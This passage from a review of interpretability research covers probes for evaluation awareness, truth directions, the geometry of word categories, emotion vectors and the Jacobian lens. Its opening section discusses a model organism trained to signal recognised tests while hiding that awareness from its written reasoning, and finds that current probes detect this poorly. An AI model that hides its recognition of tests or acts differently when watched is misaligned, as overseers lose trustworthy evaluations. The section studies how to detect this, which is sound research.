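| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe labelled nearly all the rewritten requests as evaluations. Making the requests formal without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

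Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the real distinction if the training data separates it from layout. The second column is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts and the probe could have learned to recognise each source. The opening line of a dialogue may also contain no sign of a test, so a score of 100 per cent is suspicious. A stronger experiment would leave one combination out of the training data and test the probe on it.

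Another approach is to train on prompts that look alike. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test and the other as a request for help. According to the paper, such a probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Layout can't explain the difference within a pair, but the prompts state the situation explicitly. A direction learned from the words "benchmark" and "test" may not respond when a model has to infer that it is being tested.

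### A model that marks the tests it recognises

To check that kind of inference, a researcher needs to know which prompts the model recognised as tests. Asking the model afterwards does not settle this. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer when it takes the prompt to be an evaluation. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study it.

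In the first stage of training, the model learned from 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that use § in this way. In the second, it learned to stop discussing evaluations in its written reasoning while keeping § in its answers. A system prompt identified it as a member of the invented family.

The sign depended strongly on what the model was told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0 per cent of answers, rising to 94.3 per cent when the system prompt described the conversation as an evaluation and falling to 0.0 per cent when the prompt said it was not one. Without such hints, the sign mostly followed whether the prompt looked like a test, so as a label it partly reflects layout. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8 per cent of answers to real user conversations. It correlated with the original model's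 remarks that a question looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with its remarks that the user intended to evaluate it (−0.09).

Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built one from 16 prompt pairs such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". This probe had a median AUC of 0.485 over four datasets just before the model began to reason. Its AUC reached 0.931 on one of them, a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH, but there the first word of the prompt alone ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The best probe at that position had a median AUC of 0.661, which is below the 95th percentile for twelve neutral directions (0.692).

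They also used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that reads an activation as a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. To turn the list into a score, they chose groups of words beforehand and added up the probability that the lens gave to each group. One group, taken from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic, contains only "fictional" and "simulation", with a hundred unrelated words such as "bicycle" as a control. Another readout subtracts the score of a long deployment list, with words such as "customer" and "real", from that of a long evaluation list, with words such as "exam", "benchmark" and "fake". The AUCs just before the reasoning were:

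| Dataset | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Long evaluation list minus deployment list |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| Requests with added test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Agent tasks with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns use the same activations and the same lens, so the difference comes from which words were chosen and how they were combined. A researcher who had used only the short group would have found almost no sign of evaluation awareness. The short group may suit this model badly, since an exam question is not fictional. With the long lists, "exam" and "score" could become more likely because the prompt resembles an exam, even if the model has not concluded that someone is testing it. The long-list readout was also the best of 22 on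 these same datasets, so its median probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

A third tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, reached a median of 0.632 in its best version. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods reliably detects evaluation awareness that a model does not put into words. They tested only one model organism, and its sign of evaluation awareness may not match whatever evaluation awareness other models have.

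Pushing activations along the direction from the 16 prompt pairs still changed the model's behaviour. Pushing towards "evaluation" raised how often the sign appeared on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2 per cent.

### How far truth directions transfer

The best reply to these objections is that some truth probes work on material unlike their training data. If a probe trained on sums also separates true from false statements about cities, it can't be relying on arithmetic words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews earlier evidence that truth directions transfer between topics and sentence structures, then tests how far they transfer in four Llama and Gemma models. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

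Poulis and colleagues trained a truth probe on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4, the probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it consistently classified true statements as false.

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. The product t·n is +1 whenever the city and country match. In statements without "not", n is always +1, so t and t·n are the same label, just as "black" and "mine" are the same on odd moves in Othello. The early layers seem to represent whether the city and country match, and a probe trained only on statements without "not" labels a match as true.

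In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along a direction that reverses with "not" and how much lies along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the first direction's share was about 0.38 and the second's was about 0.1. At layer 12, both were about 0.33, and in later layers the second direction dominated. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and proposed that models represent truth with two directions. Poulis and colleagues think that layer is part of a transition from the first direction to the second. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, though it counts any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

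At layer 25, the probe for simple city statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and". A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached a mean AUC of 0.96 on the statements about cities. This result is strong evidence that these models represent something more general than the wording of the training set, because neither the word "not" nor the topic can explain it.

Probes transferred poorly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the answer linearly, but along a different direction. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out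 that length contributed to the poor transfer.

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions under the two templates were almost orthogonal, and probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers when the question was present. But several differently worded questions produced closely aligned directions, which suggests that the direction depends more on whether the prompt asks the model to judge the statement than on the exact words of the request. A probe trained on one-step sums transferred better with the question present, reaching an AUC of 1.0 on the city statements. A change of template can thus alter what the model computes, so a probe that changes with the template is not necessarily faulty.

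Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers or change their activations, so these tests show only what a probe can read. The labels come from facts and sums that almost nobody disputes, so a direction that tracks what is true would score the same as one that tracks what people generally accept as true.

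## Word categories, emotion labels and the shapes they form

A word can belong to several categories at once. A robin, for example, is a bird, an animal and an organism. A language model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, so researchers can compare the vectors for birds with those for fish, or for animals in general. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) reported that related categories in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B form the corners of a geometric shape. They also reported that the direction distinguishing birds from other animals is orthogonal to the direction representing animals in general.

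The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. It places "dog" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "animal". Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 of its categories.

### Categories as corners

They start from the requirement that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's final activation should make animal words more likely but leave the odds between two animals, such as "dog" and "cat", unchanged. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final activation, so adding a vector a changes the score by the token's dot product with a. The odds between "dog" and "cat" stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with a. An ideal animal vector therefore has the same dot product with every animal word and a lower one with every other word.

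If a is the vector for "animal" and b is the vector for "bird", the difference b − a separates birds from other animals. Adding a should not change the odds between birds and other animals, and Park and colleagues prove that this requirement puts a at a right angle to b − a, so a · (b − a) = 0. The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the model can vary the probabilities of the categories freely, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

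These results describe ideal vectors. To estimate real ones, Park and colleagues applied a standard statistical method to the vectors of the words that WordNet lists under each category. The result is similar to the average of those vectors. They measured angles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Throughout the hierarchy, the cosine between a category's vector and the step from it to a subcategory's vector was close to 0.

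### How whitening changes the angles

Before measuring any angle, they whitened the unembeddings. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, and E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance over the vocabulary.

Whitening can make vectors that point in similar directions orthogonal. Suppose the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 3 along the first of two axes and 1 along the second, and the centred vectors for "bird" and "fish" are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

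The model's predictions don't determine which of the two angles is right, because they depend only on dot products between final activations and token vectors. Stretching the token vectors along one direction and shrinking the activations to compensate changes the angles between token vectors but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues chose whitening because their earlier theory requires an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal. In Gemma, the hierarchical orthogonality disappeared when they centred the vectors without whitening them. Vectors can also be whitened in more than one way. *Zipfian Whitening* points out that most methods implicitly treat all words as equally frequent, so a rare token affects the angles as much as a common one.

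### What unrelated directions look like

Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, unlike two random lines on a sheet of paper. Take two random vectors x and y of length 1 in d dimensions. Their cosine is x₁y₁ + … + x_d·y_d. Each term is as likely to be positive as negative, so the cosine averages 0. The squares of x's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. With y held fixed, the variance of the cosine is (y₁² + … + y_d²)/d = 1/d, and the standard deviation is 1/√d. This is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

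A few random vectors of the same length in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly regular simplex. If two vectors have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine. This is 1.414 when c is 0. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95 per cent of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, so their distances lie between 1.39 and 1.44. Three random vectors therefore form an almost equilateral triangle, and four form an almost regular tetrahedron. Averages of unrelated groups of words behave the same way if the groups are of similar size, because an average of random vectors also points in a random direction.

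Finding a simplex is therefore weak evidence about a model. A better test is whether words not used to estimate a category's vector also fall near its corner.

### Toasters, penguins and submarines

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on lists that should not produce any such structure. They used ChatGPT to make six groups of emotion words and five groups of about a hundred unrelated words each. An earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, includes samples of the lists, one of which starts with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

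In the plots, the nonsense groups showed the same orthogonality as animals and formed the same simplices. Both shapes also appeared when Golechha and colleagues replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones, so plots of this kind can't show that a model learned the structure. One reason is that the original plots show the same words used to estimate the vectors. For almost any hundred words in 2,048 dimensions, some direction has the same dot product with all of them.

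Golechha and colleagues raised a more specific objection about the emotion words. They expected the words for joy to have negative values on the sadness axis, because joy and sadness are opposites, but the values lay around zero. Park, replying for the original study, pointed out that this plot contained no estimate of a joy vector. He calculated one from the same word lists and found a cosine of 0.2246 between joy and sadness. That is about ten times the standard deviation for random directions, so the two vectors are neither unrelated nor opposite. The critique had also described sadness as orthogonal to the difference between sadness and joy. Park found a cosine of 0.6818 between sadness and that difference, close to the 0.71 that would result if the sadness and joy vectors were unrelated and equal in length.

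Words for opposite emotions can have a positive cosine because they share a component that words like "bicycle" lack. Suppose that "joy" is e + v and "sadness" is e − v, where e is the component shared by all emotion words, v is pleasantness, and e and v are orthogonal. The cosine is then (|e|² − |v|²)/(|e|² + |v|²), which is positive whenever e is longer than v.

### Orthogonality from overlapping lists

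High dimensions alone do not explain the right angle. If a child category's vector c and its parent's vector p were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p would be −0.71, not 0. But the categories' word lists overlap, since every bird is also on the list of animals, and this overlap can produce the right angle regardless of what the words mean.

Suppose token vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Let p be the average of N of these vectors and c the average of n of those N. Then p · p = 1/N. Each of the n shared vectors contributes 1/(Nn) to p · c, so p · c is also 1/N, and p · (c − p) = 0 for any choice of words. Golechha and colleagues make this point with invented categories called "bleggs" and "rubes". Their example uses sums, for which the result isn't 0, but the conclusion is correct for averages. Whitening can make the token vectors exactly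 orthogonal only if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so the argument holds only approximately there.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added them. In one, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, which keeps the overlap between lists but removes their meaning. The orthogonality survived, as the calculation predicts. They then estimated each category from its own random 70 per cent of words, so that the list for "bird" contained words missing from the list for "animal". The results were:

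| Test | Real unembeddings | Shuffled unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between parent and step to child, complete lists | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate 70 per cent samples | near 0 | about −0.2 |
| Position of unused words along their category's vector (1 expected) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Similarity of sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | follows WordNet | near 0 |

The value of −0.2 is about what the overlap alone would give. Only 70 per cent of the child's sampled words are now in the parent's sample, so p · c falls from 1/N to 0.7/N, where N is the size of the parent's sample. The cosine is then −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. With the real unembeddings, the cosine stays near 0 because bird words missing from the animal sample still resemble the animal words in it. The last three rows of the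 table don't depend on how a simplex looks in a plot, and they are good evidence that the model's vectors carry information about these categories.

Park and colleagues also report that adding a vector for the contrast between plants and animals raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. This adds less evidence than a causal intervention usually does. At the final layer, the change is the dot product of the added vector with the token vectors, whatever the context, and the vectors came from the complete word lists. The result therefore restates the geometry and doesn't show whether earlier layers use it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method can't handle names of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, and examines how intermediate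 layers represent hierarchies.

### From emotion words to emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, also started with a list of words, but used activations from inside the model. The researchers chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which a character feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers ran the stories through the model and recorded activations about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, then averaged the results across all the stories for each word.

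Next they subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral texts, enough to account for half the variance on those texts. The result was one vector for each word. Every emotion had stories on the same topics, so differences between topics should largely cancel out. But the number of vectors depends on the word list, so 300 words would have given 300 vectors.

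Joy and sadness had a negative cosine here, while Park found a positive one in Gemma. The models and layers differ, but the subtraction alone could change the sign. In the example with e + v and e − v, subtracting the average over emotions removes e and leaves v and −v, whose cosine is −1. Subtracting the average over a whole vocabulary leaves most of e. So whether joy and sadness look like opposites depends partly on which average the researcher subtracts. But the subtraction would not turn 171 unrelated vectors of equal length into strong opposites, because it lowers their average cosine only to −1/170, or about −0.006.

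Sofroniew and colleagues ran a PCA on the 171 vectors and found that the first component accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and the second for 15 per cent. If the vectors were unrelated, each component would account for roughly 0.6 per cent. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first component correlated with pleasantness (0.81) and the second with arousal, the intensity of an emotion (0.66). Psychologists often describe human emotions with these two dimensions.

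The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, increased activation along the "terrified" vector in late layers, although the message's wording was cheerful. In another test, the vector for a positive emotion activated in early layers in response to the phrase "not feeling" that emotion, but its activation fell to nearly zero in late layers.

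Sofroniew and colleagues had less success with another probe in the same study, which they trained to identify a character's emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 38.6 to 82.6 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario, compared with 6.7 per cent by chance. But the passages from ordinary documents that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect it had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

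### What steering changed

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors affect behaviour by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (correlation 0.71). The correlation for "hostile" was −0.74.

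They then added emotion vectors to the activations at the words describing half of the activities. Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of these activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, this effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

These vectors influence the model's choices, but the experiment doesn't show that "blissful" acts as a separate emotion. A single pleasantness axis could produce the same pattern if each vector pushed along it by a different amount. Steering with only a vector's pleasantness component, and then with only the remainder, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

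### Separate emotions or a continuous space

Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the vectors into ten clusters, including one with joy and excitement, one with sadness and grief, and one with anger and hostility. Their method, k-means, divides points into as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the points are evenly spread. The clusters also depend on which words are on the list. English has many near-synonyms for sadness, and a list that includes them will have a dense group of points there whether or not the model has a gap between sadness and other emotions. Adding fifty words for fear could also change how much variance each component accounts for.

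However, pleasantness and arousal don't fully describe the vectors, since the first two components leave 59 per cent of the variance unexplained. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, yet the "afraid" vector makes the model more likely to write "panic" and "terror", while the "angry" vector makes "rage" and "fury" more likely. The data support discrete emotions in the sense that emotions differ in specific ways, but they do not show borders between emotions like the one between one-digit and two-digit numbers in Cacioli's study. All these results fit a continuous space with many dimensions, which the 171 words divide into regions.

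Averages over 1,200 stories hide how much the stories for neighbouring words overlap, so they are poor evidence for borders between emotions. A sharper test would use texts that move from irritation to rage in small, equal steps and check whether the activations jump at some point. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) calls emotion labels circular as explanations and proposes using semantic primes, a set of basic meanings, instead. That would replace one set of human labels with another without showing whether the borders exist.

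### Shapes that come from the training text

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the geometry they found surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into vectors, might show similar structure when applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains why this could happen for word categories.

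Their explanation starts from word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from how often words appear near one another. They found that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to appear together in text, and that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. Word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximate a normalised measure of co-occurrence.

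Take four words, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Suppose that the measure is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the two plants or the two animals, and 0.2 for a plant with an animal. The directions along which the four vectors vary are the eigenvectors of this table of numbers, and each eigenvalue gives the strength of one pattern:

| Pattern | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
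| All four together | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| Plants against animals | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 |
| Flower against tree | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

The broad division is stronger than the fine ones because words of the same kind co-occur more often than words of different kinds. The method also produces the right angles without being given a hierarchy. The vectors for "bird" and "fish" have equal length, so their difference is orthogonal to their sum, which points in the direction of "animal".

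Nava and Wyart prove that the order from broad to fine holds for larger trees and confirm it in word2vec. The unembeddings of Gemma-2B, one of the models in the original study, have the same pattern. Nava and Wyart also cite work that derives other shapes from co-occurrence. Attributes with separate values, such as gender, form parallelograms, while continuous ones, such as the season of a month or the location of a city, form circles and maps. A single learning process can produce both discrete and continuous arrangements, depending on the text.

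The hierarchical pattern is in the vectors whether or not anyone compares them with WordNet, so none of this makes it a measurement artifact. Nava and Wyart call it "real and robust". Their result weakens the inference that a model with such a geometry must have a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. It doesn't rule out such a mechanism, because later computation could use the pattern whatever its origin.

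WordNet still shaped their sample. They kept only unambiguous nouns that are single tokens in Gemma, and their main tests used trees three levels deep in which every category splits in two. This sample can't show whether a tree is the best description of the whole vocabulary. But the tree alone would not produce the order from broad to fine. If random words were placed at the same positions, their co-occurrence would not follow their distance in the tree, and the theory predicts no such order for them.

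## The Jacobian lens and concepts with a one-token name

Every category or emotion vector depends on a list of words that a researcher compiled. A lens needs no such list because it converts an intermediate activation into a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand which concepts the model uses. But the output is always a ranking of tokens, even if the activation contains nothing that a token can name.

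*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Donnelly and colleagues used to look for evaluation awareness. The title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. This is the part that a person can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar, made up of representations of words the model could say. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

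### From the logit lens to the J-lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation h as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the vector as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector is h plus the later layers' contributions, which the logit lens ignores. This matters little near the end of the network, but an earlier layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one that makes the model output the word.

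Suppose activations have two coordinates and the unembedding vector for "spider" is (1, 0). A middle layer stores the concept as (0, 1), and later layers add the second coordinate to the first, so (h₁, h₂) becomes (h₁ + h₂, h₂). The final vector is (1, 1), which gives "spider" a score of 1. The logit lens applies the unembedding vector directly to the middle-layer activation (0, 1), which gives a score of 0.

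The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear map for each layer, trained to make the lens's output match the model's final output as closely as possible. This training rewards anything that helps predict the final output, including results that the later layers have yet to compute. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer.

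The J-lens measures the effect of the later layers directly. If a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount, the final-layer vectors shift at position t and at later positions t′. For a small enough change, the shift at each position is a fixed matrix multiplied by the change. This matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. In the example it has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The J-lens uses an average of such matrices:

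J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts resembling training text. In the example, J_ℓ turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), which gives "spider" its score of 1. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's J-lens vector, a direction at layer ℓ that on average makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later.

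Much of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from including later token positions. Once a model has read "Michael Jordan", it may retrieve "basketball" long before that word is a likely next token. Nanda (2026), whom Anthropic asked to review the work, notes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single token position score only slightly better than the logit lens.

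### What the average leaves out

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to output a word when a concept is active and how it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general tendency and dilutes effects specific to a few prompts. Suppose the "spider" direction makes "spider" more likely in every prompt, but makes "eight" more likely only when the prompt asks about legs. If one prompt in a thousand does so, the average contains only a thousandth of the effect on "eight". The J-lens will then return "spider" even for the question about legs. This is useful for finding intermediate steps, but the lens can't show how the model uses the concept in a particular prompt.

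Effects can also cancel when they are averaged. If a language model followed a game the way Othello-GPT does, it would have a direction that makes "black" more likely after odd moves and less likely after even ones. The average effect would be zero, so the J-lens would show no colour, even though the model used colour at every move.

Nanda attributes the Jacobian lens's advantage over the tuned lens to the size of the change each one measures. A regression compares contexts with and without a concept, so it picks up everything that later layers infer from the concept. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger those inferences. For example, suppose x is 1 if a text is about spiders and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds "eight" whenever x exceeds 0.5. A regression of "eight" on x has a slope of 1. The derivative is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, because a tiny change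 from either value does not cross the threshold.

That difference depends on how the activations are distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem from statistics to show that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope of the best linear fit from an activation to the average of the final-layer vectors that follow. In the example, if x were Gaussian, it would sometimes lie close to 0.5, where a tiny change does add "eight", and the two methods would agree. The J-lens can therefore differ from such a regression only to the extent that real activations are not Gaussian.

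Yan and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3-8B, a small share of the position pairs in the average accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. They rebuilt the lens from the largest 20 per cent and counted how many combinations of layer and position had the intermediate concept among their top ten tokens. Across six tasks the mean count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, although it fell slightly on questions that need two facts. They describe the work as unfinished. The number of prompts seems to matter less than the choice of positions. According to Nanda, the original study's comparisons show that ten prompts do almost as well as a thousand.

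### How many words an activation contains

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors may be able to produce any activation. Describing an activation as a sum of words is therefore informative only if the number of words is limited. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that can be written as a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less, and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". For a real activation, an algorithm looks for the closest such sum, called the activation's J-space component. The remainder is the activation minus this component.

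The limit does not make the answer unique. Suppose the J-lens vectors for "horse", "striped" and "zebra" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (1, 1) is then both the sum of "horse" and "striped" and √2 times "zebra". An algorithm that starts with the best match will choose "zebra", whose dot product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for each of the others. A ranked list will show all three words. If the vocabulary had no token for "zebra", both methods would return "horse" and "striped". The two descriptions fit the activation perfectly, but neither shows whether the model treats the animal as one concept or two.

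The same ambiguity affects the limit of 25. Gurnee and colleagues added words to the sum until another word improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this happened at a median of about 25 words. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, suspect that the method inflates the number, because several tokens may describe different aspects of one object. They put human working memory at three or four items.

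An experiment with word lists supports them. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its J-lens readout included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When the model read a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after it had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had read appeared at any one comma, even when Gurnee and colleagues counted every middle layer. A single layer showed one or two. The figure of 25 therefore measures how many vocabulary entries it takes to describe an activation, which can be far more than the number of separate things the model is tracking.

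### Swapping words the model is about to say

J-lens vectors describe effects on what the model says, so changing how much of them the activations contain should change what it says. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activations contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

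To find out whether the J-space has a special role, they needed representations that did not come from the J-lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into a J-space component of 16 words and a remainder. The J-space component contained a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size:

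| What they swapped | Trials in which the new word reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers might detect the concept in the remainder and write it back as a word. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this by clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates (holding them at their values from an unedited run). The remainder then had no effect.

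The equal scaling favours the J-space component. This component has 6.5 per cent of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), while the remainder is almost as long as the whole. Making them equal enlarges the J-space component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The table therefore shows that a push along the J-space is far more effective than a push of the same size elsewhere, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size. The choice of outcome also favours the J-space component, because the outcome is a spoken word and J-lens vectors are built to influence spoken words.

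### Swapping words the model never says

Reasoning is a harder test because the word the researchers swap appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swaps changed the answer to match the new word 70 per cent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

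The swap could also work if the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6", because exchanging the animals would then insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer at different depths. Intermediate swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

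They also repeated the comparison between the J-space and the rest. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it in different words, and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. On 90 prompts, swapping this part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder worked 28 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent with the J-space clamped. However, the clamp also keeps the original concept's words in place, and these may push the model back towards its original answer. Part of the drop could come from that push rather than from blocking the only route by which the remainder affects the answer.

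Some examples are difficult to explain without intermediate steps. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "coming fight". After an edit replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 followed several layers later, and 49 came last. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order by editing activations at different depths.

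A concept in a workspace should also be available for many purposes. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. Most failures involved concepts that were barely present in the readout before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that do not match their tokens. The failed swaps fit both explanations, but only the second would make the failure an artifact of the tool.

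### Information that does not reach the readout

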